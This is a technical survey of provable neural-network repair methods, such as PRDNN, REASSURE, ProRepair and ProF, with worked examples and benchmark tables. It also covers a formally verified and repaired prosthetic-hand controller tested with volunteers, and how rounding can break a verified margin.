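The number of pieces limits the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results showing that this number grows roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which would give about 90,000 pieces with two inputs and 2.4 trillion with five. Their program repairs a network on lines and two-dimensional slices through the input space, but not on full five-dimensional regions.

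### Results for PRDNN

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the program on three networks. It met the conditions for every input in each repair set below. In the table, generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar faulty inputs not used in the repair.

| Task | Parameters | Layer changed | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 difficult photographs | 727,626 | Best of ten | 5.3 points | Not measured | 8.5 minutes |
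| 100 lines from clean to foggy digits | 88,010 | Second of three | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 10.9 minutes |
| The same lines | 88,010 | Last | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Ten slices of ACAS Xu property 8 | 13,350 | Last | 0 | 94.7 points | 21 seconds |

In the photograph task, the network was 93.6 percent accurate on ordinary images but 18.6 percent accurate on the difficult ones. The linear program had a solution for seven of the ten layers and no solution for two, and it ran out of time on the remaining one. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 images, but it had a drawdown of 13.4 to 15.4 points and took between 82 and 153 minutes. The comparison slightly favours PRDNN because the researchers chose the best layer by its drawdown on the same 500 or so images that they used to report it.

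In the fog task, each line runs from a clean digit to a foggy copy, so it covers every amount of fog in between. The repaired network is guaranteed to classify every point on the 100 lines correctly. Fine-tuning can check only sampled points, but with good settings it generalised better, gaining 60 points with a drawdown of 3.2 points, and took 1.6 seconds. With other settings, its drawdown was 31.4 points. Well-tuned training can be just as accurate as the linear program, so the linear program's main advantages in this experiment are that itProvides a guarantee and needs no settings.

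Property 8 allows either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express an either-or condition, so at each corner point the researchers required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher. Only a repair to the last layer could satisfy the resulting conditions.

The repaired network correctly handled 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples from outside the repaired slices, and it stayed correct on all 5,466 sampled inputs that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning left 216 counterexamples uncorrected, compared with 290 for the repair, but it made 650 of the correct answers wrong. Because 290 counterexamples remain, the repaired network still violates property 8. Its guarantee covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional input space.

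A list of adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer, has the same limitation. In a 2019 progress report on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, Guidotti and colleagues found that repaired classifiers resisted the adversarial examples on the list but remained vulnerable to the attack in general. An attacker can look for a new image after the repair, so correcting known images does not replace proving robustness around them.

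### Keeping the original architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, the PRDNN group's next program, which returns an ordinary network with the same layout as the original. APRNN describes a region by its corners and guarantees the property at every point inside it.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that APRNN requires each unit to be in the same state, on or off, at every corner of the region. If a unit's input is a linear function over the region and is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout. The network is then linear over the whole region, so conditions at the corners are enough to cover all of it.

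This requirement can rule out good repairs. In the example network, h2 is off at z = 0.5 and on at z = 1.5. To keep h2 in one state over that whole range, a repair would have to move the point where it switches on, for instance by lowering its bias from −1 to −1.5. The output would then rise in a straight line up to z = 1.5, and c1 would have to fall to 0.53 to keep the output below 0.8. Dividing the range at z = 1 avoids this, but a network with many units may need many such divisions.

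The number of corners also doubles with each added input. A box with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners, and Ma and colleagues report that APRNN needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to repair one. In their tests on handwritten digits, APRNN lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 points when fewer than ten pixels varied, but by up to 20.13 points when 16 did.

### Patch networks

The example network's output exceeds 0.8 only between z = 0.8 and z = 1.2. Subtracting

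ReLU(z − 0.8) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 1.2)

caps the output at exactly 0.8 in that range and changes nothing outside it. No choice of c1 and c2 can do this, because each of them affects outputs over a wide range. The repair has no drawdown, but it adds three units to a network that had two.

Fu and Li's program, REASSURE, builds such patches automatically. It repairs a whole linear piece of the network at a time, in three steps:

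1. It finds the linear piece that contains the faulty input, using the on and off states of the units.
2. It solves a linear program for a correction p that satisfies the property throughout the piece and whose largest value is as small as possible.
3. It builds a "support network" g that equals 1 on the piece and falls quickly to 0 outside it, and adds

ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K)

to the original output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets.

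On the piece, g = 1, so the added terms equal ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where g = 0, both terms are zero. Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists, and that if g falls steeply enough, the patch leaves distant pieces unchanged and keeps correct neighbouring pieces correct. The repaired network also remains continuous.

In the example, the correction for the piece from z = 0 to z = 1 could be −0.2z. This lowers the output at z = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.4, although 0.5 was already acceptable, so the hand-written patch is more precise. REASSURE guarantees that neighbouring pieces stay correct, but it may change outputs that were already correct.

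Fu and Li tested the program on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but 87 linear pieces violated this property. They checked for side effects on 79 pieces that satisfied the mirror-image property for an intruder on the right.

| Pieces repaired | Accuracy with REASSURE | Accuracy with PRDNN | Correct pieces broken by REASSURE | Correct pieces broken by PRDNN |
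|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 0% | 4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.1% | 0% | 8% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% | 0% | 8% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |

The original network was 97.9 percent accurate. REASSURE repaired all 87 pieces in 2.5 seconds, while PRDNN took 26 seconds and spent most of that time finding the corners. But each REASSURE patch added an average of 66 parameters, so the full repair added about 5,700 and nearly tripled the size of the network. The extra ReLUs may also make the repaired network harder to verify.

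Patches generalise poorly when the linear pieces are small. Fu and Li repaired a digit recogniser on 100 misclassified test images, and its test accuracy rose from 98 to 99 percent. The test set contains 10,000 images, so correcting those 100 accounts for the whole gain. Ma and colleagues compare such a repair to a look-up table.

*REGLO*, a later program from the same group, repairs global robustness, which limits how much a small input change can alter the output anywhere in a region. A network can violate this limit only where its slope is too steep, and the slope of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece. REGLO therefore looks for the steep pieces and uses convex optimisation to calculate the smallest weight change that repairs them. If a change of 0.1 in z may alter the example network's output by at most 0.08, the original slopes of 1 and −1 are too steep. Changing the weights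 to (0.8, −1.6) reduces the slopes to 0.8 and −0.8, which satisfies the limit.

### Repairing the early layers

ProRepair, the program by Ma and colleagues, is based on the idea that changing a network's last layers can disrupt decisions about many other inputs. It divides the network into early layers, which turn the input into features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. It then changes only the early layers so that a faulty input produces better features.

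The preimage is the set of feature values for which the later layers give an acceptable answer. In the example network, the features are h1 and h2, and the preimage of "at most 0.8" is every pair with h1 − 2·h2 ≤ 0.8. The faulty input z = 1 gives the pair (1, 0), which is outside the preimage.

Calculating the whole preimage of a larger network is impractical, so ProRepair searches for a small box inside it. It places a box around the current features and uses straight-line bounds to check whether every point in the box gives an acceptable answer. If not, it uses the bounds to choose a direction, moves the centre that way and tries again. In the example, a suitable box has h1 from 0.7 to 0.8 and h2 from 0 to 0.1, because its worst corner gives exactly 0.8. ProRepair then trains the early layers until the faulty input's features fall inside the box, which guarantees an acceptable answer for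 that input.

To repair a region, the program repeats the following steps:

1. It uses bounds on the whole network to find the input that seems to violate the property most.
2. If the real network fails there, it repairs that point.
3. It bounds the output again and stops if the bounds prove the property everywhere.
4. Otherwise, it splits each unproved part of the region in half, along the input whose range and influence on the output give the largest product.

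This method is close to the loop of retraining on counterexamples, but it adds the box, which gives training a target that is certain to be acceptable, and splitting, which helps the program find faults that loose bounds would hide. The final proof makes the result sound. The program may fail, and it stops if the region has split into more than 10,000 parts.

Ma and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 ACAS Xu networks. They occasionally called α,β-CROWN's complete method because bounds alone could not settle some difficult cases. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks in an average of 4.4 seconds. APRNN repaired eight in 20 to 26 seconds each, even though the researchers had divided its input region into more than 500 parts beforehand. A simpler version of ProRepair that always split the widest input repaired 34 in an average of 7.5 seconds.

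They did not measure drawdown on these networks because the ACAS Xu training and test sets are not public. They could have compared each repaired network with its original on random inputs, as Boetius and colleagues did. They also left out SpecRepair, although it had succeeded on the same property. ProRepair has a clear advantage over APRNN, but the experiment does not show that it is better than other ways of retraining on counterexamples.

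Drawdown and generalisation are easier to compare on handwritten digits. Ma and colleagues tested four repair programs on a network with layers of 100 units. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and stripes, they gave every program 100 corrupted images that the repaired network had to classify correctly. All four programs succeeded on every image.

| Program | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Accuracy on other foggy digits | Average time |
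|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 96.3% | 75.3% | 23.2% | – |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 5 seconds |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 56.2% | 100 seconds |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 23.2% | 32 minutes |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 81.9% | 1.6 seconds |

REASSURE had no drawdown and almost no generalisation. ProRepair generalised best and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on clean digits. PRDNN improved accuracy on foggy digits by only 7 points here, compared with more than 40 in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment. The two experiments used different networks and different repair sets. Sotoudeh and Thakur used lines from clean to foggy images, which contain far more information than the 100 separate images used here. How well a repair generalises therefore depends on the repair set the developer supplies as well as on the program.

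Correcting every listed input is a weak measure of success, because a repair can make a network much less accurate on other inputs. Ma and colleagues also repaired "backdoors", hidden patterns that an attacker has trained a network to misclassify. One traffic-sign classifier, much larger than the models above, was 97.6 percent accurate on ordinary signs. PRDNN and APRNN both corrected all 50 listed images with the hidden pattern, but PRDNN reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 8.4 percent and APRNN reduced it to 5.4 percent. ProRepair corrected the same images and kept accuracy on ordinary signs at 96.7 percent.

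ProRepair can handle regions with more varying inputs because it does not list their corners. On small colour images, it succeeded in all 50 attempts with 40 varying inputs and in 41 of 50 with 160. It also made a digit recogniser robust to changes of up to 0.001 in all 784 pixels in 49 of 50 attempts. Ma and colleagues say the verifier is the main limit, since a repair cannot finish until the verifier proves the property.

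### Fairness as a mixed-integer program

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents ProF, which trains the early layers and calculates new weights for the last one. For each person in a repair set, ProF considers the whole group of people whom the network must treat alike to be individually fair.

ProF first bounds the features that such a group of people can produce. It trains the early layers to narrow these bounds, using a few hundred ordinary examples to preserve accuracy. It then calculates the smallest change to the last layer that makes each group's scores either all at least 0, meaning yes, or all below 0, meaning no. A binary variable represents the yes or no for each group, so the problem is a MILP.

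The bounds affect how much the last layer has to change. An example network in the paper has an age-like input x1 between 0 and 8, another input x2 between −1 and 1, and the output

y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x1 + 6x2) − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − 6x2).

Suppose the repair has to make y at least 0 for everyone by shrinking both weights of 0.1 equally. Interval bounds allow each ReLU to reach 14 and their sum to reach 28, so the weights would have to shrink to 1/28, or about 0.036. But raising x2 increases one ReLU's input and lowers the other's, so the true sum never exceeds 16 and weights of 0.0625 would be enough. ProF's straight-line bounds partly account for this opposing effect and limit the sum to 19.6, so the weights only have to shrink to 0.051.

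These bounds create a difficulty because the constraint multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. ProF removes this product using duality, a standard result that converts the linear program for finding the worst features into one with different variables. For any given weights, both programs have the same optimal value, so the guarantee still holds.

The researchers repaired networks for nine combinations of data set and protected attribute, using four data sets and 100 people in each repair set. Before repair, an average of 9.2 percent of the people in a repair set could receive a different decision because of the protected attribute. ProF reduced this to zero in every case. Across the full data sets, the average rate fell from 10.56 to 0.43 percent, and on 100,000 randomly generated people it fell from 4.79 to 0.33 percent. Repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by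 2.27 points.

The guarantee covers only the people in the repair set and those similar to them, so a few unfair cases remain elsewhere. After repair for sex and for age, both German Credit networks treated every tested person fairly, but their accuracy was 69.67 percent, about what approving everyone would give. As with FaVeR, the repaired networks may be fair only because they approve nearly everyone.

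### Searching without a proof

Other programs look for better weights by trial and error. They usually begin with fault localisation, which estimates which units or weights are most responsible for the wrong outputs, then change only those. Arachne and CARE use particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate sets of weights move towards the best ones found so far. CARE chooses the units by estimating each one's causal effect on the output. NNrepair also begins with fault localisation but uses a constraint solver to adjust the suspect weights.

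Ma and colleagues class all three as non-provable because the repaired network may still violate the property. This happened when the developers of ProF tested CARE on their fairness problems. CARE reduced the average share of unfairly treated people in the repair set from 9.2 to 3.3 percent. It lowered accuracy by 2.37 points, about as much as ProF did, and took 244 seconds on average.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which chooses units using Shapley values. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings according to how much each player adds to the possible teams. Calculating them exactly for a network would take far too long, so SHARPEN approximates them with one backward pass. It ranks the layers, then looks for suspect units in the highest-ranked ones.

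SHARPEN then repeatedly tries random changes to the chosen weights, tracking which weights work best when they change together. The search needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any nonlinear function. On a score that combines repair with accuracy, SHARPEN beat earlier methods by up to 10.56 percent at removing backdoors, 5.78 percent at resisting adversarial images and 11.82 percent at reducing unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2 percent. In the paper's backdoor example, however, fault localisation compares the faulty model with a clean one. A developer who has a clean model could often use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

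These results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, faults and scores. *AIREPAIR* (2023) addresses this with a platform that runs several existing repair tools on the same model.

The lack of a guarantee matters less for a small model, because a developer can run a verifier after the search. If the verifier proves the property, the repair is as trustworthy as one from a linear program. For a controller, the developer would also have to check how the new outputs affect later inputs. A failed search doesn't show that repair is impossible, since a better set of weights may exist that the program never tried. A linear program can show that no change to the chosen layer meets the stated conditions, and the developer can then try another layer, relax a condition or add a patch.

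## A prosthetic-hand controller verified, repaired and tested with people

Most experiments on repair measure its effects on stored data. In *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (2019), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues also tested it with people. They verified and repaired a controller that turns muscle signals into hand movements, and 18 able-bodied volunteers used it to move a simulated hand.

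### From muscle signals to movement

Contracting muscles produce small voltages that electrodes can measure through the skin. Many people who have lost a hand can still contract the forearm muscles that used to move it, so these signals can control a prosthesis. The standard clinical system has two electrodes, and the user steps through the available movements with a switching signal (Nowak, Bongers and colleagues, *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee using incremental machine-learning-based myocontrol*, 2023). A learned controller would let the user attempt the movement instead, but such controllers have been unreliable. Meattini, Nowak and colleagues point out in *Automated Instability Detection for Interactive Myocontrol of Prosthetic Hands* (2019) that simple body-powered arms beat advanced muscle-controlled ones at the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for users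 of assistive devices.

Guidotti and colleagues used a bracelet with eight sensors. Their software smooths the signals, so the controller's input x is eight numbers that grow as the muscles contract harder. Each participant rested, made a fist (a "power grasp"), and bent the wrist each way while the software recorded the signals. For the motors that close the hand, the training label was 0 at rest and 1 for the recorded full grasp, so the model has to estimate the values in between.

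That model is a weighted sum of D cosines:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Dφ_D(x), where φᵢ(x) = √2·cos(ωᵢ·x + βᵢ).

Here ωᵢ·x is the sum of the eight readings, each multiplied by its own random number. The computer draws every ωᵢ and βᵢ once and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. Training uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With 300 cosines, the controller has 300 trained weights for each motor and 2,700 fixed random numbers.

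The result approximates a Gaussian kernel model. In *Stable myoelectric control of a hand prosthesis using non-linear incremental learning* (2014), Gijsberts, Bohra and colleagues proposed this design for hand prostheses because a small amount of new data can update it as the user's signals change.

### A stronger grasp that opens the hand

Let x_rest be the average signal at rest and x_grasp the average signal during the recorded full grasp. The points

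x(t) = x_rest + t·(x_grasp − x_rest)

form a straight line, with rest at t = 0 and the recorded grasp at t = 1. Guidotti and colleagues assume that a harder grasp moves the signal further along this line, because muscles stay roughly coordinated as force increases.

The training data contain nothing beyond t = 1, and the output of a model with a Gaussian kernel tends to return to zero far from its training examples. In one example from the study, the output for a power grasp starts to fall after t = 1 and reaches zero near t = 2. A person who squeezes harder to steady a slipping object would make the hand let go of it.

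Two cosines are enough to reproduce the fault. The function

f(t) = 0.5 − 0.5·cos(πt)

is 0 at rest and 1 at the recorded grasp, as it should be, but it is 0 again at t = 2. (The constant 0.5 counts as a cosine with zero frequency.)

A linear model would keep rising, but Nowak and colleagues explain that it would not fit the signals well enough. Recording stronger grasps would also help, but Guidotti and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it can cause muscle strain, fatigue and frustration. They instead required that

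f(x(t)) ≥ 1 for every t from 1 to t_max,

where t_max is the strongest signal the sensors can register. The software caps the output at 1 before moving the hand, so the property means that grasping harder than in training always keeps the hand fully closed. It does not require the grip to strengthen steadily between t = 0 and t = 1, or the wrist to stay still during a grasp. The researchers suggest both as further properties to verify.

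### The repair loop and dReal's answers

The verifier in this study is dReal, an SMT solver for formulas that contain functions such as cosines. NeVer had to replace its sigmoids with boxes, whereas dReal can work on the cosines directly. The repair program repeats these steps for each action:

1. dReal searches the line for a value of t at which the output is below 1.
2. If it finds one, the program generates artificial muscle signals around that point, with the same spread as the recorded signals.
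3. The program labels these signals by extending the straight line from 0 at rest to 1 at full grasp, and adds an offset that the researchers estimated by experiment. At t = 1.5, for example, the label is 1.5 plus the offset. Motors that the action does not use get the label 0.
4. Ridge regression fits the weights again to the old and new data.

The loop ends when dReal finds no more violations. The extra data doesn't require anyone to squeeze harder, because its labels are based on how the researchers think the hand should respond.

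Formulas with cosines are difficult because no algorithm can settle all of them when the variables have unlimited ranges. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the problem becomes solvable if every variable has a limited range and the solver may use a small tolerance δ. The sensors' limits provide the range. dReal then gives one of two answers:

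- "Unsatisfiable" means that no t in the range violates the property. This answer is exact, so it is a proof.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that some t would violate the property if the quantities in the formula could shift by up to δ. The model itself may or may not violate it.

Suppose the lowest output on the range is 1.0005 and δ is 0.001. The property holds, but dReal may still report a violation. Guidotti and colleagues say their final guarantee holds within the approximation set by δ. The guarantee is stronger than that under Gao and colleagues' definition, because δ affects only the "satisfiable" answer.

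A false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair but never to a false proof. If a model barely met the limit, repeated false alarms could keep the loop running, so it helps if the artificial labels push the output well above 1.

dReal searches much like branch and bound, with interval arithmetic supplying the bounds. If it cannot discard an interval of t that is already very narrow, it reports a δ-satisfiable point there. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers, so users do not have to rely entirely on the solver's own code.

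The loop holds the weights constant whenever dReal runs. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended tolerance-based solving to questions like the full repair problem, which is to determine whether any weights satisfy the property at every t. Its method also relies on counterexamples.

### Two experiments with a virtual hand

Participants sat in front of a screen with two hands on it. One showed a target position, and the other followed the participant's muscle signals. To complete a task, the participant had to match the target to within 15 percent and hold the position for 1.5 seconds. Each task had a 15-second limit.

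Each person attempted 36 tasks in random order, using three controllers. One was unrepaired and one had gone through the dReal loop. For the third, a plain grid search replaced dReal and checked the output at steps of 0.001 in t.

Six people took the ordinary version of the test. With the dReal repair they completed 79 percent of tasks on average, but the differences in success rate between the controllers were not statistically significant. Both repairs increased the share of time that the output was high enough for the target. The researchers expected this, because a repaired controller accepts a wider range of muscle force. Repair took an average of 15.3 seconds with dReal and 10.7 seconds with the grid search.

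Another twelve people did a version of the test designed to provoke the fault. The software multiplied the controller's output by 0.75, so the grasp recorded in training closed the hand only three quarters of the way. Participants responded by squeezing harder, which took them past t = 1.

| Average result | Unrepaired | Repaired with dReal | Repaired with grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 14.58% | 46.53% | 45.83% |
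| Share of time with high enough output | 12.8% | 46.8% | 42.6% |
| Total time on target in failed tasks | 0.45 s | 2.13 s | 2.30 s |
| Time to repair | – | 16.7 s | 14.1 s |

If each controller was used for a third of the tasks, the success rates correspond to 21, 67 and 66 tasks out of 144. Both repairs were significantly better than no repair, and they differed by one task.

More than half of the tasks still failed after repair. In the failed tasks, participants spent over two seconds on target in total, but success required 1.5 seconds without a break. They could often reach the target but not hold it, and the repair was not meant to fix that problem.

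The experiment shows that the fault can make a hand almost unusable and that repair removes much of the problem. The researchers deliberately made the fault common, so the results don't show how often it occurs in daily life. The ordinary test is closer to normal use, but with six people it could have detected only a large difference in success.

### Why the unproved repair did as well

The two repairs used the same kind of artificial data and differed only in how they searched for violations. A grid with steps of 0.001 can miss only faults narrower than that, and nobody can hold a muscle contraction steady to one part in a thousand. The trial is therefore evidence for repair, but not for any practical benefit from the proof. A proof is meant to rule out rare faults, and 144 tasks are too few to measure a difference in how often those occur.

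If the 15 percent tolerance meant that the hand had to reach at least 0.85, the weakened controller's output before scaling had to reach 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13. The proved property guarantees only 1, so in that case participants' success must have depended on the artificial labels, which both repairs used and which encourage the output to keep rising beyond t = 1.

A useful control would have been a third repair that added artificial data at a few fixed points, such as t = 1.5 and t = 2, without searching. If it had done equally well, the search would be useful only for checking the result.

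The repairs had near-identical success rates, but a trial with twelve people could easily miss a difference of several percentage points, because individual rates varied by about 20 points. Guidotti and colleagues prefer the dReal version because of its guarantee, but they expect its computing time to rise dramatically on harder problems. They expect the grid search to scale better, although a grid also becomes impractical when a property covers many inputs at once.

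Both repairs check only a line through an eight-dimensional space. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that muscle fatigue or extreme flexion could move the signals off the line.

### Repairing the same controller with a linear program

In *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) repaired the same type of controller without artificial data. The controller's output is linear in its weights, just as a neural network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer, so a linear program can calculate new weights.

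Their program checks evenly spaced points on each action's line and picks the one with the worst violation. It adds a condition for that point to a linear program, solves for new weights and checks again. The weights must satisfy these conditions:

- The output at the average resting signal is exactly 0.
- The output at the average full-grasp signal is within a tolerance e of 1.
- The output at every bad point found so far is at least 1.

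The linear program minimises the sum of the total change in the weights, the error on a sample of the training data, and e, subject to these constraints.

The two-cosine example shows how this works if a third cosine is available:

f(t) = a + b·cos(πt) + c·cos(πt/2).

The original weights are a = 0.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0. If the sensors' limit is t = 2, the worst violation is there, where the output is 0. If we ignore the tolerance and the training error, the conditions are a + b + c = 0 at rest, a − b = 1 at the recorded grasp and a + b − c ≥ 1 at t = 2. The smallest total change that meets them gives a = 0.75, b = −0.25 and c = −0.5. The output now rises from 1 at t = 1 to 1.125 at t = 4/3, then falls back to 1 at t = 2, so adding the condition at t = 2 repairs the whole range.

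The researchers tested the method on 18 data sets, each with 320 samples from human participants. They varied the number of cosines and included every 10th, 50th or 100th training sample (32, 6 or 3 samples) in the error term. The table gives some of the average results for power grasps.

| Cosines | Samples in the error term | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
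| 10 | 32 | 0.0140 | 0.4370 | 7 s |
| 100 | 32 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 40 s |
| 300 | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 179 s |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0157 | 110 s |
| 150 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0349 | 36 s |
| 200, 250 or 300 | 3 | – | Repair failed | – |

Every successful setting took less than three minutes on average. With 300 cosines and 32 samples, the root mean squared error rose from about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three samples, the linear program was barely constrained to preserve the controller's other outputs, and the mean squared error grew about 40-fold even with 150 cosines.

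Ten cosines were too few for a useful repair. The repaired controller had a mean squared error of 0.437, which is worse than the 0.25 that a controller that never closes the hand would get if the data contained equal numbers of all four actions.

Guidotti and colleagues write that the procedure succeeded in all their tests, but also report three settings in which it failed on all 18 data sets. The solver ran into numerical problems when the error term had three samples and the model had 200 or more cosines. The researchers measured all errors on the training data, and nobody used these repaired controllers to move a hand, so the effect on users is unknown.

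They also describe the repaired controller as mathematically guaranteed to be safe. But they check only evenly spaced points, and this alone proves nothing about the values of t between them.

### Closing the gaps with a slope bound

A Lipschitz constant, or limit on the slope, would turn this check into a proof. Along the line, each term of the controller becomes √2·wᵢ·cos(αᵢt + γᵢ), where αᵢ = ωᵢ·(x_grasp − x_rest) and γᵢ is a constant. The slope of cos(αᵢt + γᵢ) is never steeper than |αᵢ|, so the slope of the whole sum is never steeper than

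L = √2·(|w₁α₁| + … + |w_Dα_D|).

With grid points a distance s apart, the output therefore cannot fall more than L·s/2 below the lowest value on the grid.

For the repaired three-cosine example, which has no factor of √2, L = 0.25π + 0.5·(π/2), or about 1.57. The lowest output on a grid with steps of 0.001 is 1, so the output is at least 1 − 0.0008 at every t from 1 to 2. This proves a limit of 0.999, and a hand that is 99.9 percent closed is closed for practical purposes. To prove a limit of exactly 1, the linear program would have to constrain the output to be slightly more than 1 at the points it checks.

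A real controller may have large weights that mostly cancel out, which would make L much larger than the true slope. Suppose L is 100 and t runs from 1 to 3. Checking t in steps of 0.001 would prove the limit only to within 0.05, while steps of 0.00002 would prove it to within 0.001. The smaller steps require 100,000 points, or 30 million cosines for a model with 300 of them. An ordinary computer can evaluate those in about a second. A program could also skip many points, since an output of 1.5 at one point rules out a violation within 0.005 of it.

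The same calculation could have added a proof to the grid search in the human trial with almost no extra computation. For a property along a single line, a developer can therefore get a guarantee without using a slower method.

Gao and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that tolerance-based solving is possible. They rewrite a formula so that a solution makes certain functions zero, and choose a grid fine enough that no function changes by more than δ/4 between a grid point and the points around it. In the simplest case, with one function, the solver computes the function's value at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If every computed value is at least δ/2 from zero, the true values on the grid are at least 3δ/8 from zero and the function is at least δ/8 from zero everywhere, so the formula has no solution. If some computed value is closer to zero than δ/2, the true value at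 that point is within 5δ/8 of zero, so the solver can correctly report a solution within the tolerance.

A slope bound also limits how much the output can change when a signal strays from the line. Guidotti and colleagues suggest in the myocontrol study that the smoothness of cosines probably gives some extra safety for such signals. Let K = √2 Σ |wᵢ|‖ωᵢ‖, where ‖ωᵢ‖ is the length of ωᵢ. The output at distance r from the line differs by at most K·r from the output at the nearest point on the line. If the output is at least 1 everywhere on the line, it is therefore at least 1 − K·r at that distance. When K is large, this guarantee is useful only close to the line.

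### Later controllers and trials with amputees

No published study appears to have tested a verified and repaired hand controller with amputees. The closest later work is on a powered ankle. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), Majd, Clark and colleagues repaired a network with three layers of 32 ReLU units that predicts the ankle angle from the motion of the leg. They call this the first property-driven repair applied to a real physical device.

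The repair method changes one layer by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program, and it guarantees the property only at the samples used for the repair. An able-bodied person walked for ten minutes with the prosthesis attached to a special brace. The repaired controllers kept the ankle angle between −14 and 24 degrees and limited its rate of change to 2 degrees per second. A guard could also enforce both limits, so the walk does not show that repair was necessary.

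A restriction that depended on the upper leg's angle was harder to satisfy. In simulation, the repair corrected 93 percent of the violations in unseen samples, compared with 76 percent for retraining. The repair made only 0.11 percent of the originally safe samples unsafe. Majd and colleagues also propose running the repair in a loop with a sound verifier. If the loop ended, the guarantee would cover every input in the specified set.

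Amputees have used the cosine controller, but without verified repair. Nowak and colleagues followed one man for 13 months and 31 sessions as he used a motorised hand for household tasks. When control became unreliable, he repeated an action and the software updated the model within seconds. By the end he could control four actions reliably, and he completed tasks about as quickly as with his own two-electrode prosthesis. He never learned to separate a precision grasp from a power grasp, and the researchers replaced it with a pointing gesture.

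Each update would call for a new proof, and a check based on the slope bound would be fast enough to repeat every time.

Other failures come from changes in the signals. Meattini and colleagues trained the same type of controller with five able-bodied people and one amputee only while they were seated, then asked them to carry a mug between a low and a high position. They used a separate classifier to detect when the hand did not do what the user intended. Its balanced error, the average of its error rates on failures and on normal operation, was 18.86 percent. A proof along a line recorded in one posture would not rule out failures caused by another posture.

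Better training data can help with posture. Gigli (2024) developed a procedure that updates the model during recording and directs the user to collect data where it is needed. Di Domenico, Boccardo and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Upper-Limb Prosthesis Myocontrol via High-Density sEMG and Incremental Learning*, studied changes over months. They used 64 electrodes to record seven people, one of them born without a hand, in six sessions, and compared fixed classifiers with ones that learn from each new session. Some of these classifiers also use random features, but they choose one of seven movements instead of setting a grip strength, so verifying one would require a different property.

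Newer controllers also attempt more movements. The controller in *Online Adaptation for Myographic Control of Natural Dexterous Hand and Finger Movements* (Betthauser, Greene and colleagues, 2024) predicts the positions of seven hand and wrist joints at once. *MyoGestic* decoded five gestures in real time from three people with amputations. More outputs mean more properties to write, including that one movement must not trigger another.

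*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compares controllers that need no per-user calibration. The weights of such a controller are fixed, so a developer could verify them before anyone wore it. But the line from rest to full grasp differs from person to person, so the property would have to cover a range of lines.

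## From a verified model to a device in use

Calling a device safe requires three claims. The model on paper must satisfy its property, the program on the chip must satisfy it too, and the property must be strong enough to keep the whole system out of danger. Most verifiers establish only the first. Rounding, file conversion and wrongly scaled inputs can make the program behave differently from the model. Even a program that matches the model exactly can steer a system into danger, because its outputs affect its later inputs.

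### How rounding uses up a margin

One of the repaired example networks computes f = 0.8·h1 − 1.6·h2. The proof that its output never exceeds 0.8 treats both weights as exact. Suppose an engineer stores them as 8-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127, all multiplied by the same scale. The larger weight sets the scale at 1.6/127, or about 0.0126. The weight −1.6 becomes exactly −127, but 0.8 becomes 63.5 and must be rounded. If the program rounds it up to 64, the stored weight and the output at z = 1 are both about 0.806, which exceeds the limit. If the program rounds it down to 63, the stored weight is about 0.794 and the output stays within the limit.

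The proof had no margin because the linear program made the smallest change that met the limit, which left the output exactly at that limit. Requiring an output of at most 0.79 would give weights of 0.79 and −1.58, and the rounded network would peak at 0.796. A repair that minimises change should therefore aim for a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

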